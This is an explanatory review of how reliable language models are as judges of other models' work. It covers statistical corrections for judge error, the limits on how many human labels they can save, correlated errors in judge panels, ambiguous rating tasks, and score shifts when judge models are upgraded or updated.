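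At a true rate of 50%, using the same judge would take about 650 labels to get an interval 10 points wide. Having people mark a random sample would take about 385. For a single estimate by this method, a judge this weak therefore increases the number of labels needed, unless its error rates are already known from earlier work.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the labels more efficiently. People label a random sample of the work the judge marks, and the researchers subtract the judge's average error on that sample from its average over all the work. For example, suppose the judge passes 70% of all answers. On the sample, it passes 68% and people pass 60%, so the estimate is 70 − 8 = 62%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. PPI++ would need about 240 labels in the case above.

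If the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is right, researchers using the Rogan–Gladen method can measure them once and reuse them for other systems, even ones that are much better or worse, whereas PPI needs new labels for each system.

### When the error rates differ between systems

That condition often fails, because one system's wrong answers may be more convincing than another's. Suppose systems A and B are both right half the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the right answers from either. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 60% of B's, so it passes 55% of A's answers and 65% of B's. If we correct both totals with the error rates measured on A, we get the correct 50% for A but 64% for B. The correction widens the false gap from 10 points to 14.

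In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a worse case with real data. Mistral Large judged answers to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions from two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
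| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge's raw verdicts favoured Qwen, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the error much larger. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but the interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly favoured Gemma but estimated its lead at three times the true size.

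Youden's J, the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. J was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between systems. In mathematics, even that check gave no clear warning, because the difference in J could have been due to chance.

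The figures for AI and human reviewers could have the same problem. Kim and colleagues had no pairs from two humans in their labelled set, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the error rates apply to such pairs. In that set, 29% of the non-matching pairs concerned the same part of the paper, which probably makes them easy to mistake for matches. Among pairs from two humans, the share was only about 9%. If all three false alarms came from pairs about the same part of the paper, the corrected human figure would be nearer 5.8% than 3.4%, and the ratio would fall back to about 3.6.

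Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring error rates separately for different kinds of output. A version of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows this, but each kind of output then needs enough labels of its own.

Correcting for a known bias without checking against labels is also risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrected for a judge's preference for long answers. The correction helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality, but made results worse on SummEval, where people had rated longer summaries higher (a correlation of 0.79).

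### The limit on saving human labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels corrections of this kind can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, n human labels combined with unlimited verdicts from the judge are worth at most n / (1 − ρ²) human labels alone. They also proved that ρ² is at most ½ if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. A correction can then at best halve the number of human labels needed.

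Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge gives 900 correct verdicts. The model has given 100 wrong answers, and the judge has made 100 mistakes. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so half its rejections are false. Researchers using it would still need about 56% of the original labels. If the judge instead catches 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, they would need 80%.

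The proof assumes right-or-wrong verdicts, human labels on a random sample, and a correction that is right on average whatever the judge's errors. It also treats the judge as a black box, so the correction can't use knowledge of which questions the judge is more likely to get wrong. Relaxing these assumptions seems to help only a little. In the paper's tests, using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts saved more labels, but still less than half of them when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Sampling different types of question separately rarely cut the labels needed by more than half for the strongest models.

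The more important condition is that the judge is no more accurate than the model. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, the limit on how much it can reduce the number of human labels rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2/ε. For example, a judge that correctly classifies 96% of good answers and 96% of bad ones could reduce 1,000 human labels to about 180 if the model is right 70% of the time, but only to about 540 if the model is right 96% of the time.

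In Dorner and colleagues' tests, which used models from 2024 and earlier, yes-or-no verdicts cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Today's judges are far better, but so are the models they evaluate, and the limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the model it evaluates. A developer testing its newest model usually has no stronger judge available.

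The limit need not apply to a judge if checking the work is easier than doing it. Reference answers can make checking easier, as they did for GPT-4o on the financial questions. Experts still have to write or check these answers, but each one can be reused for every later model, unlike a label on one model's answer.

Without any correction, a weaker judge can rank better models lower. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers become the marking key. Models X and Y both get those 80 right, but X gets only 5 of the other 20 right while Y gets 15. X matches the key on 95 questions and Y on only 85, because each extra right answer contradicts the key. Even a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time for each model can put two models in the wrong order when their true scores are up to 10 points apart.

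### Panels that make the same mistakes

How much a majority vote of several judges improves accuracy depends on how often they err on the same cases. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the three always err on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

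Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly one model's errors correlate when it votes several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The table applies their statistical model to three judges that are each right 80% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
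|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| 0.3 | 83.6% | 92.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 84.7% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

At an error correlation of 0.7, two extra votes add only half a percentage point to accuracy. The last column matters more to anyone who treats agreement among judges as proof, because it shows that a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right when the judges are independent but only slightly more reliable than a single judge's when their errors are highly correlated.

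Mixing models from different developers didn't make their errors independent either. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than independent judges would, and the three models in the university essay study did no better together than the best one alone. The gain from a panel can't be predicted from the number of judges, so it needs to be measured on labelled cases.

Panels can still help find more faults, as they did with the planted errors in psychology papers, because only one reviewer needs to notice each error.

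### Work with several defensible verdicts

All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks where more than one verdict is reasonable. For example, a joke may be toxic in one setting and harmless in another. If a rater has to answer yes or no, nobody will know that the rater would also have accepted the other answer.

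This can make a worse judge look better. In this invented example, two judges decide whether 100 comments are toxic:

| Comments | Human raters' choice | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 clearly harmless | No | No | No |
| 10 clearly toxic | Yes | Yes | No |
| 30 where either answer is reasonable | No | Yes | No |

Judge B agreed with the raters more often than Judge A did (on 90% of the comments versus 70%), but B missed every clearly toxic comment, while A never gave an unreasonable answer.

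Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. Another option is to add a "maybe" answer for raters to use whenever both answers are reasonable. A verdict then counts as correct if it is one of the reasonable answers. If the user needs a single decision, someone has to choose a rule, such as removing a comment if at least half the raters think "toxic" is a reasonable description. This is a policy choice, and people with the same ratings could choose different rules.

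The choice also affects corrected totals. In the example, 10% of the comments are toxic if only clear cases count, and 40% if arguable cases count too. Correcting Judge A's total against the raters' forced choices would reduce it from 40% to 10%. This would treat Judge A's different policy as an error. Guerdan and colleagues warn that PPI and rankings based on the Bradley–Terry model can be misleading for this reason.

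When the researchers tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method. They defined good performance within their own framework, so the gap shows how much the definition matters but can't establish which definition is right. The final study found the same problem across nine models and eleven rating tasks, according to daily.dev's *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a summary of the researchers' blog post.

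Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness rather than from several answers being defensible. Clearer instructions can also remove some disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the rater lacks context, from vagueness, where a term such as "stereotype" is poorly defined. Where context is missing, as in some HealthBench conversations, supplying it would be better than accepting every verdict.

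Accepting several answers also makes the test easier. If raters accepted both answers for every comment, a judge that guessed at random would score 100%. Researchers who use this method should also report accuracy on the cases with only one acceptable answer. Judge A was right on all 70 of those, and Judge B on 60.

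## What happens to the evidence when models are replaced

The main studies tested models from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026, and developers have since replaced most of them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can tell who wrote a text, lists three OpenAI releases within six months: GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

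The table lists the best-known judges in each study. "From" means the testing can't have begun before that date, because the newest judge didn't exist yet.

| Study | Work judged | Judges | When tested | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Chat answers | GPT-4, Claude-v1 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Financial and mathematical answers | GPT-4o | From May 2024 | 2025 |
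| OpenAI's HealthBench | Medical answers | GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Biswas and colleagues | AI conference papers | GPT-5 | From 2025 | 2026 |
| Kim and colleagues | *Nature* papers | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro | From December 2025 | 2026 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | University-level proofs | GPT-5.2 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | From December 2025 | 2026 |
| Norman and colleagues | Pairs of answers | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | March–April 2026 | June 2026 |
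| OpRaise | University essays | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash | From March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Litvak | Psychology papers | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | March–June 2026 | 2026 |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Computer use by agents | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | From July 2026 | 2026 |
| Subramanian | Web tasks by agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 | From September 2026 | 2026 |
| Sorani and colleagues | Research-level proofs | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | From September 2026 | 2026 |
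| *Current in December 2026* | | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | | |

Some researchers deliberately keep an old judge. *RECITE* (October 2026), a paper on revising the entry criteria of medical trials, used GPT-4o when the model was more than two years old. It checked GPT-4o against ten experts on the same task and found a QWK of 0.69, within the range for pairs of experts (0.53 to 0.82). For the paper's purpose, that result is better evidence than a newer model's high score on a different test.

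### Tests of the newest models

No research paper published by early December 2026 seems to test Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra as a judge, though their developers may have done so privately. There is a little evidence on each model's immediate predecessor and on Gemini 4.

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) had models grade the work of coding agents against detailed criteria. On 293 verdicts, Gemini 4 Argon agreed with a software engineer 85% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 86%. A second engineer agreed with the first 85% of the time. But when all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before confirming or overturning it, which probably raised all these figures. The benchmark's current grader is a fourth model, GPT-6 Sol, which the published comparison doesn't include.

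The three models differed more when choosing the better of two attempts at a task. Gemini 4 Argon chose the same attempt as the engineer in 14 of 15 pairs, Fable 5.1 in 13 and GPT-6 Astra in 9. Fifteen pairs are too few to rank the models.

In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, annotators marked a sample of criteria without seeing the verdicts of the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. The judge agreed with them 89.9% of the time (κ = 0.75). The annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they agreed with only 10 of its 17 fails. Someone using this judge should therefore check its fails first.

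*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and two other judges for self-preference and found no clear sign of it. The test used only 184 messages, so it could easily have missed a modest bias.

### Upgrades that bring no clear gain

To measure the effect of an upgrade, researchers need to give the old and new judges the same work and prompt. Yang and colleagues did this with four successive MiniMax releases (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7) and four sizes of Qwen3. The judges compared pairs of answers from three collections, which had 419, 894 and 1,997 usable pairs. For each upgrade, the researchers counted the pairs that only the old judge got right and those that only the new one got right, then tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

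Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next, and none of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain. The only clear improvement came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. The MiniMax judges had room to improve, since on one collection the best judge reached a κ of 0.75, while human annotators reached 0.92.

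The MiniMax releases may still not be interchangeable. If a new release corrects 30 verdicts but gets wrong 30 others that the old one got right, its accuracy stays the same although 60 verdicts have changed. The test could also have missed small gains. If two releases differed on 15% of the LLMBar pairs, the newer one would have to be about 4 percentage points more accurate for the difference to be significant.

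Small gains can add up over several releases, as the rise in κ from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench suggests. But a newer model can be worse at a particular task. Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer of the errors planted in psychology papers than Opus 4.6 did. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety test for robots and similar systems, GPT-5 agreed with human experts more than Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and two other newer models did, though most of those four are small and cheap.

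### A judge whose scores broke down

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined changes that an accuracy figure can hide. They used open models, which anyone can download, and identified each version by its hash, a code that changes if the model's files change, so they could be sure which version produced each score. The old and new versions scored the same machine-learning research proposals, which came from conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. The researchers finalized their prompts and analysis plan before collecting the scores.

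| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed proposals | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Increase over rerunning the same version | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |

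Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which makes its scores useless for choosing among them. Its written explanations were still specific to each proposal, so somebody who checked the new judge by reading a few of them would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When asked to list defects instead of giving a score, the model found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones.

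The fault depended on the prompt and the task. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores, and the same model still distinguished good work from bad when judging code reviews. The 59% turnover in the top 30% overstates the effect of replacing the model, because the old version was already inconsistent. By the paper's figures, rerunning a single Mistral version would change about 45% of the selection.

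The other two upgrades made the judges better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than Gemma 3 did, so some of its disagreement with the older version was probably an improvement. But Gemma 3's scores can't be converted into Gemma 4's by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points, so comparing old and new proposals requires scoring the old ones again.

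The newer versions might have scored differently because they knew more about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave both Qwen versions the same facts about each proposal, and did the same with the Gemma versions. This barely changed the gap between the old and new versions' scores, and irrelevant facts had about as much effect as relevant ones.

A prompt that suits the old model may not suit its replacement. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer prompt raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy from 94.8% to 98.0% but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 99.6% to 82.3%.

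### Marks and rankings under a new judge

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five model upgrades in the study changed the average mark.

| Upgrade | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
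| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' marks would have fallen by 133 points even though their writing was no worse. The school would not have detected the drop by checking the correlation with human marks, because that correlation rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

When one judge model replaces another, comparisons between pieces of work often change less than the scores do. In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered every system's score on one type of question by 9 to 15 points. One system's lead over another went from 48.0 points to 48.1, though another lead shrank from 18.2 points to 12.2. *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese finance exams, found that a second judge changed no model's overall score by more than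 1.7 points and left the ranking unchanged, but only 128 examples per model needed a judge.

A new judge that is stricter than the old one may have found real faults or may just apply a different rule. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of AI answers about data centres and the environment, GPT-6 Astra flagged 18 of 185 claims that GPT-4o had accepted. Two human raters had both accepted 15 of the 18, and 11 of those 15 raised the same question of scope. Someone has to decide whether GPT-6 Astra is right about that question before counting the 11 as errors.

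### Closed models and silent updates

Closed models are harder to study in this way because their developers don't release the files. Users send each request to a company's servers and can't check that the same model answers in March and in June. The company also controls the software that runs the model, which may affect the verdicts. It can withdraw an old version too. Amazon's cloud service cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, before the model had marked any of the English essays.

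Zhang and Yang compared dated versions of two closed models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and found the newer one stricter. But they present this only as a description, because a dated version doesn't guarantee that the files or settings stayed the same.

The model name in a request is often a label that the provider can reassign to a different version. *AlienBench* (2026) recorded the version behind each name it used. For example, a request for "claude-opus-5.5" went to a version dated 21 September 2026. Recording that date lets other researchers see when the version changes. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that even a fixed version name can't rule out an unannounced change unless the service also returns a fingerprint, a code identifying the configuration that produced the reply. The study checked this code on every call to its main judge.

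### Re-scoring the same items

If an AI product's scores fall from one month to the next, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two explanations with anchor items, a fixed set of work that people have already marked. The judge rescores these items at regular intervals. Since the items never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

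Suppose a school uses a model to mark essays out of 100 and keeps 20 old essays with teachers' marks as anchors.

| Average mark | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, on new essays | 66 | 60 | −6 |
| Judge, on the 20 anchors | 68 | 63 | −5 |
| Teachers, on the 20 anchors | 65 | 65 | 0 |

The judge has become about 5 marks stricter, so only 1 mark of the fall could reflect the pupils' writing. The judge's January marks are enough to detect this change, but the teachers' marks are needed to tell whether it is an improvement. The judge's average used to be 3 marks above the teachers' and is now 2 below, which is slightly closer.

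With 20 anchors, this estimate is rough. If the change in the judge's mark has a standard deviation of 6 across anchors, the judge has become between 2 and 8 marks stricter. The true change in the pupils' writing could then be anywhere from a fall of 4 marks to a rise of 2, even before counting chance differences between the January and June essays. With 100 anchors, the range would narrow to between a fall of about 2 marks and no change.

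These are realistic numbers of anchors. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 anchors (essays marked by both versions) were enough to detect four of the five upgrades at least 86% of the time, but detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100. Correcting the Sonnet 4.6 marks with 100 anchors removed the false 133-point fall on average, though a typical correction was still off by about 7 points.

Li's method is designed for continuous monitoring. To test it, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of 1,200 chatbot answers. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring after every five answers, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs, but typically needed about 500 answers, or roughly 100 re-scorings, to do so. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring after every 20 answers, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

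Frequent checking requires a special statistical test. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score will eventually produce a false alarm by chance. In Li's simulations, this common practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's test limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how often the user checks the results.

Li also tested a harsher scoring prompt, which made the product seem to get worse. The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the product's scores do, or within a set number of answers afterwards. With that number set to 300, it attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those runs the product had also got worse, but the method can't report both changes at once, so the user has to correct the judge first and then check the product again.

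Human marks matter even if the judge never changes. In *Beyond the Document* (2026), the judges regraded 60 old answers alongside later batches, and 97% to 100% of the pass-or-fail verdicts stayed the same. The judges were stable, but the study had no human marks to show whether they were right.

Anchors must also resemble the work that the judge will mark. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on Zhang and Yang's anchors but by 0.73 on the other proposals, so a correction based on the anchors would have been too small. Users should probably also keep their anchors private, because future models might otherwise be trained on them.

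### How long specially trained judges stay useful

A trained judge that runs on its owner's computers doesn't change unless the owner changes it, but the work it judges still changes. Singh, Xu and colleagues tested how much that change matters in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026). They trained three open models in three ways to pick the correct answer from a pair, mainly on olympiad-style mathematics. The answers came either from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 or from mostly newer, stronger ones such as Gemma 3.

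All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers did worse on the weaker models' answers, so the drop in accuracy evidently comes partly from a mismatch with the training material. The stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

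New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they hadn't been trained on, by as much as 10.2 points, even when the answers came from the same group of models.

Prompting makes more sense where the questions change often, because the user can switch to a newer model without collecting new training examples. Training is better suited to a stable task with many labelled cases, as in ClinConsensus. The study compares trained judges only with one another, so it doesn't show that prompted judges lose less accuracy over time. An open model with a fixed prompt avoids both unannounced updates and the cost of training.

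*Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) compares prompted and specialised models more directly. The best prompted model scored 0.60 for overall agreement with the reference verdicts, and the best specialised model scored 0.52. But the reference verdicts came from other models, which may share the prompted models' tendencies.

Prompted judges also need new checks when the work changes. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) rechecked its judge when it added answers from newer models. The judge agreed with the researchers on whether a description was faithful for 102 of 105 answers, but it had called every description faithful and so missed all three inaccurate ones.

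### Which findings are likely to last

Accuracy scores and rankings will go out of date fastest, because they apply to particular model versions. The direction of a judge's errors can change just as quickly. Judges of web agents were too generous in 2025 and too strict in 2026, and Sunkavalli's model upgrades raised some marks and lowered others. Next year's model may therefore be harsher or more lenient, and a correction made for this year's may not suit it.

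Reference answers will probably stay useful for longer. They helped GPT-4 in 2023, GPT-4o on financial questions, and newer models on physics answers. The benefit should shrink on questions that newer models can solve but remain on those they can't.

The statistical results don't depend on which model is used. The arithmetic of chance agreement always holds, and the limit Dorner and colleagues proved applies to any judge that meets its assumptions.

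Test designs will stay useful longer than most of the test sets. Judges already score about 96% on JudgeBench, so it will soon be of little use for testing the best ones, but researchers can build harder pairs of answers in the same way. They can also test any model by swapping the order of two answers or planting an error.

Local checks will probably remain necessary too, because a judge's performance depends on the combination of model, prompt and task. Mistral Small 3.2 failed as a judge of research proposals but worked as a judge of code reviews, and a user could not have predicted this from any general benchmark.

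### Evidence that is still missing

Few studies repeat one protocol as each new model appears. Norman and colleagues tested old and new models side by side, but only once. Most other comparisons between model generations also change the work, the prompt or the human markers. To repeat a protocol, researchers have to run the old and new models while both are available, and keep the same human-marked work for years. These requirements are a bigger obstacle than cost, since Sunkavalli's 110,571 model calls cost about $460.

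There is also little evidence on frontier models with their default reasoning settings. Norman and colleagues switched off or restricted reasoning in several models, and Sunkavalli limited each reply to 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The effect of these limits is hard to predict, because reasoning helped models check code in PaperBench but made GPT-5.6 Sol worse at recognising impossible tasks.

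Most of the evidence concerns English. There are useful studies in Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese, but far fewer in languages with little text online. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 1,238 answers about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria and gave higher average scores than a human annotator on every measure. The judge is old and there was only one annotator, so this doesn't show how a current model would do. English results aren't always more stable. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the judges' order from lenient to strict stayed almost the same in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably in English (0.56).

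The hardest gap to fill is in evidence about work that the available experts can't judge. No program can check a new medical theory or a long policy analysis, and planted errors test only whether a model finds mistakes that somebody knew how to make. Researchers could collect work that took experts months to settle, hide the outcome and have a model evaluate the work. This would test models on the hardest work that people can still check, but not on harder work.
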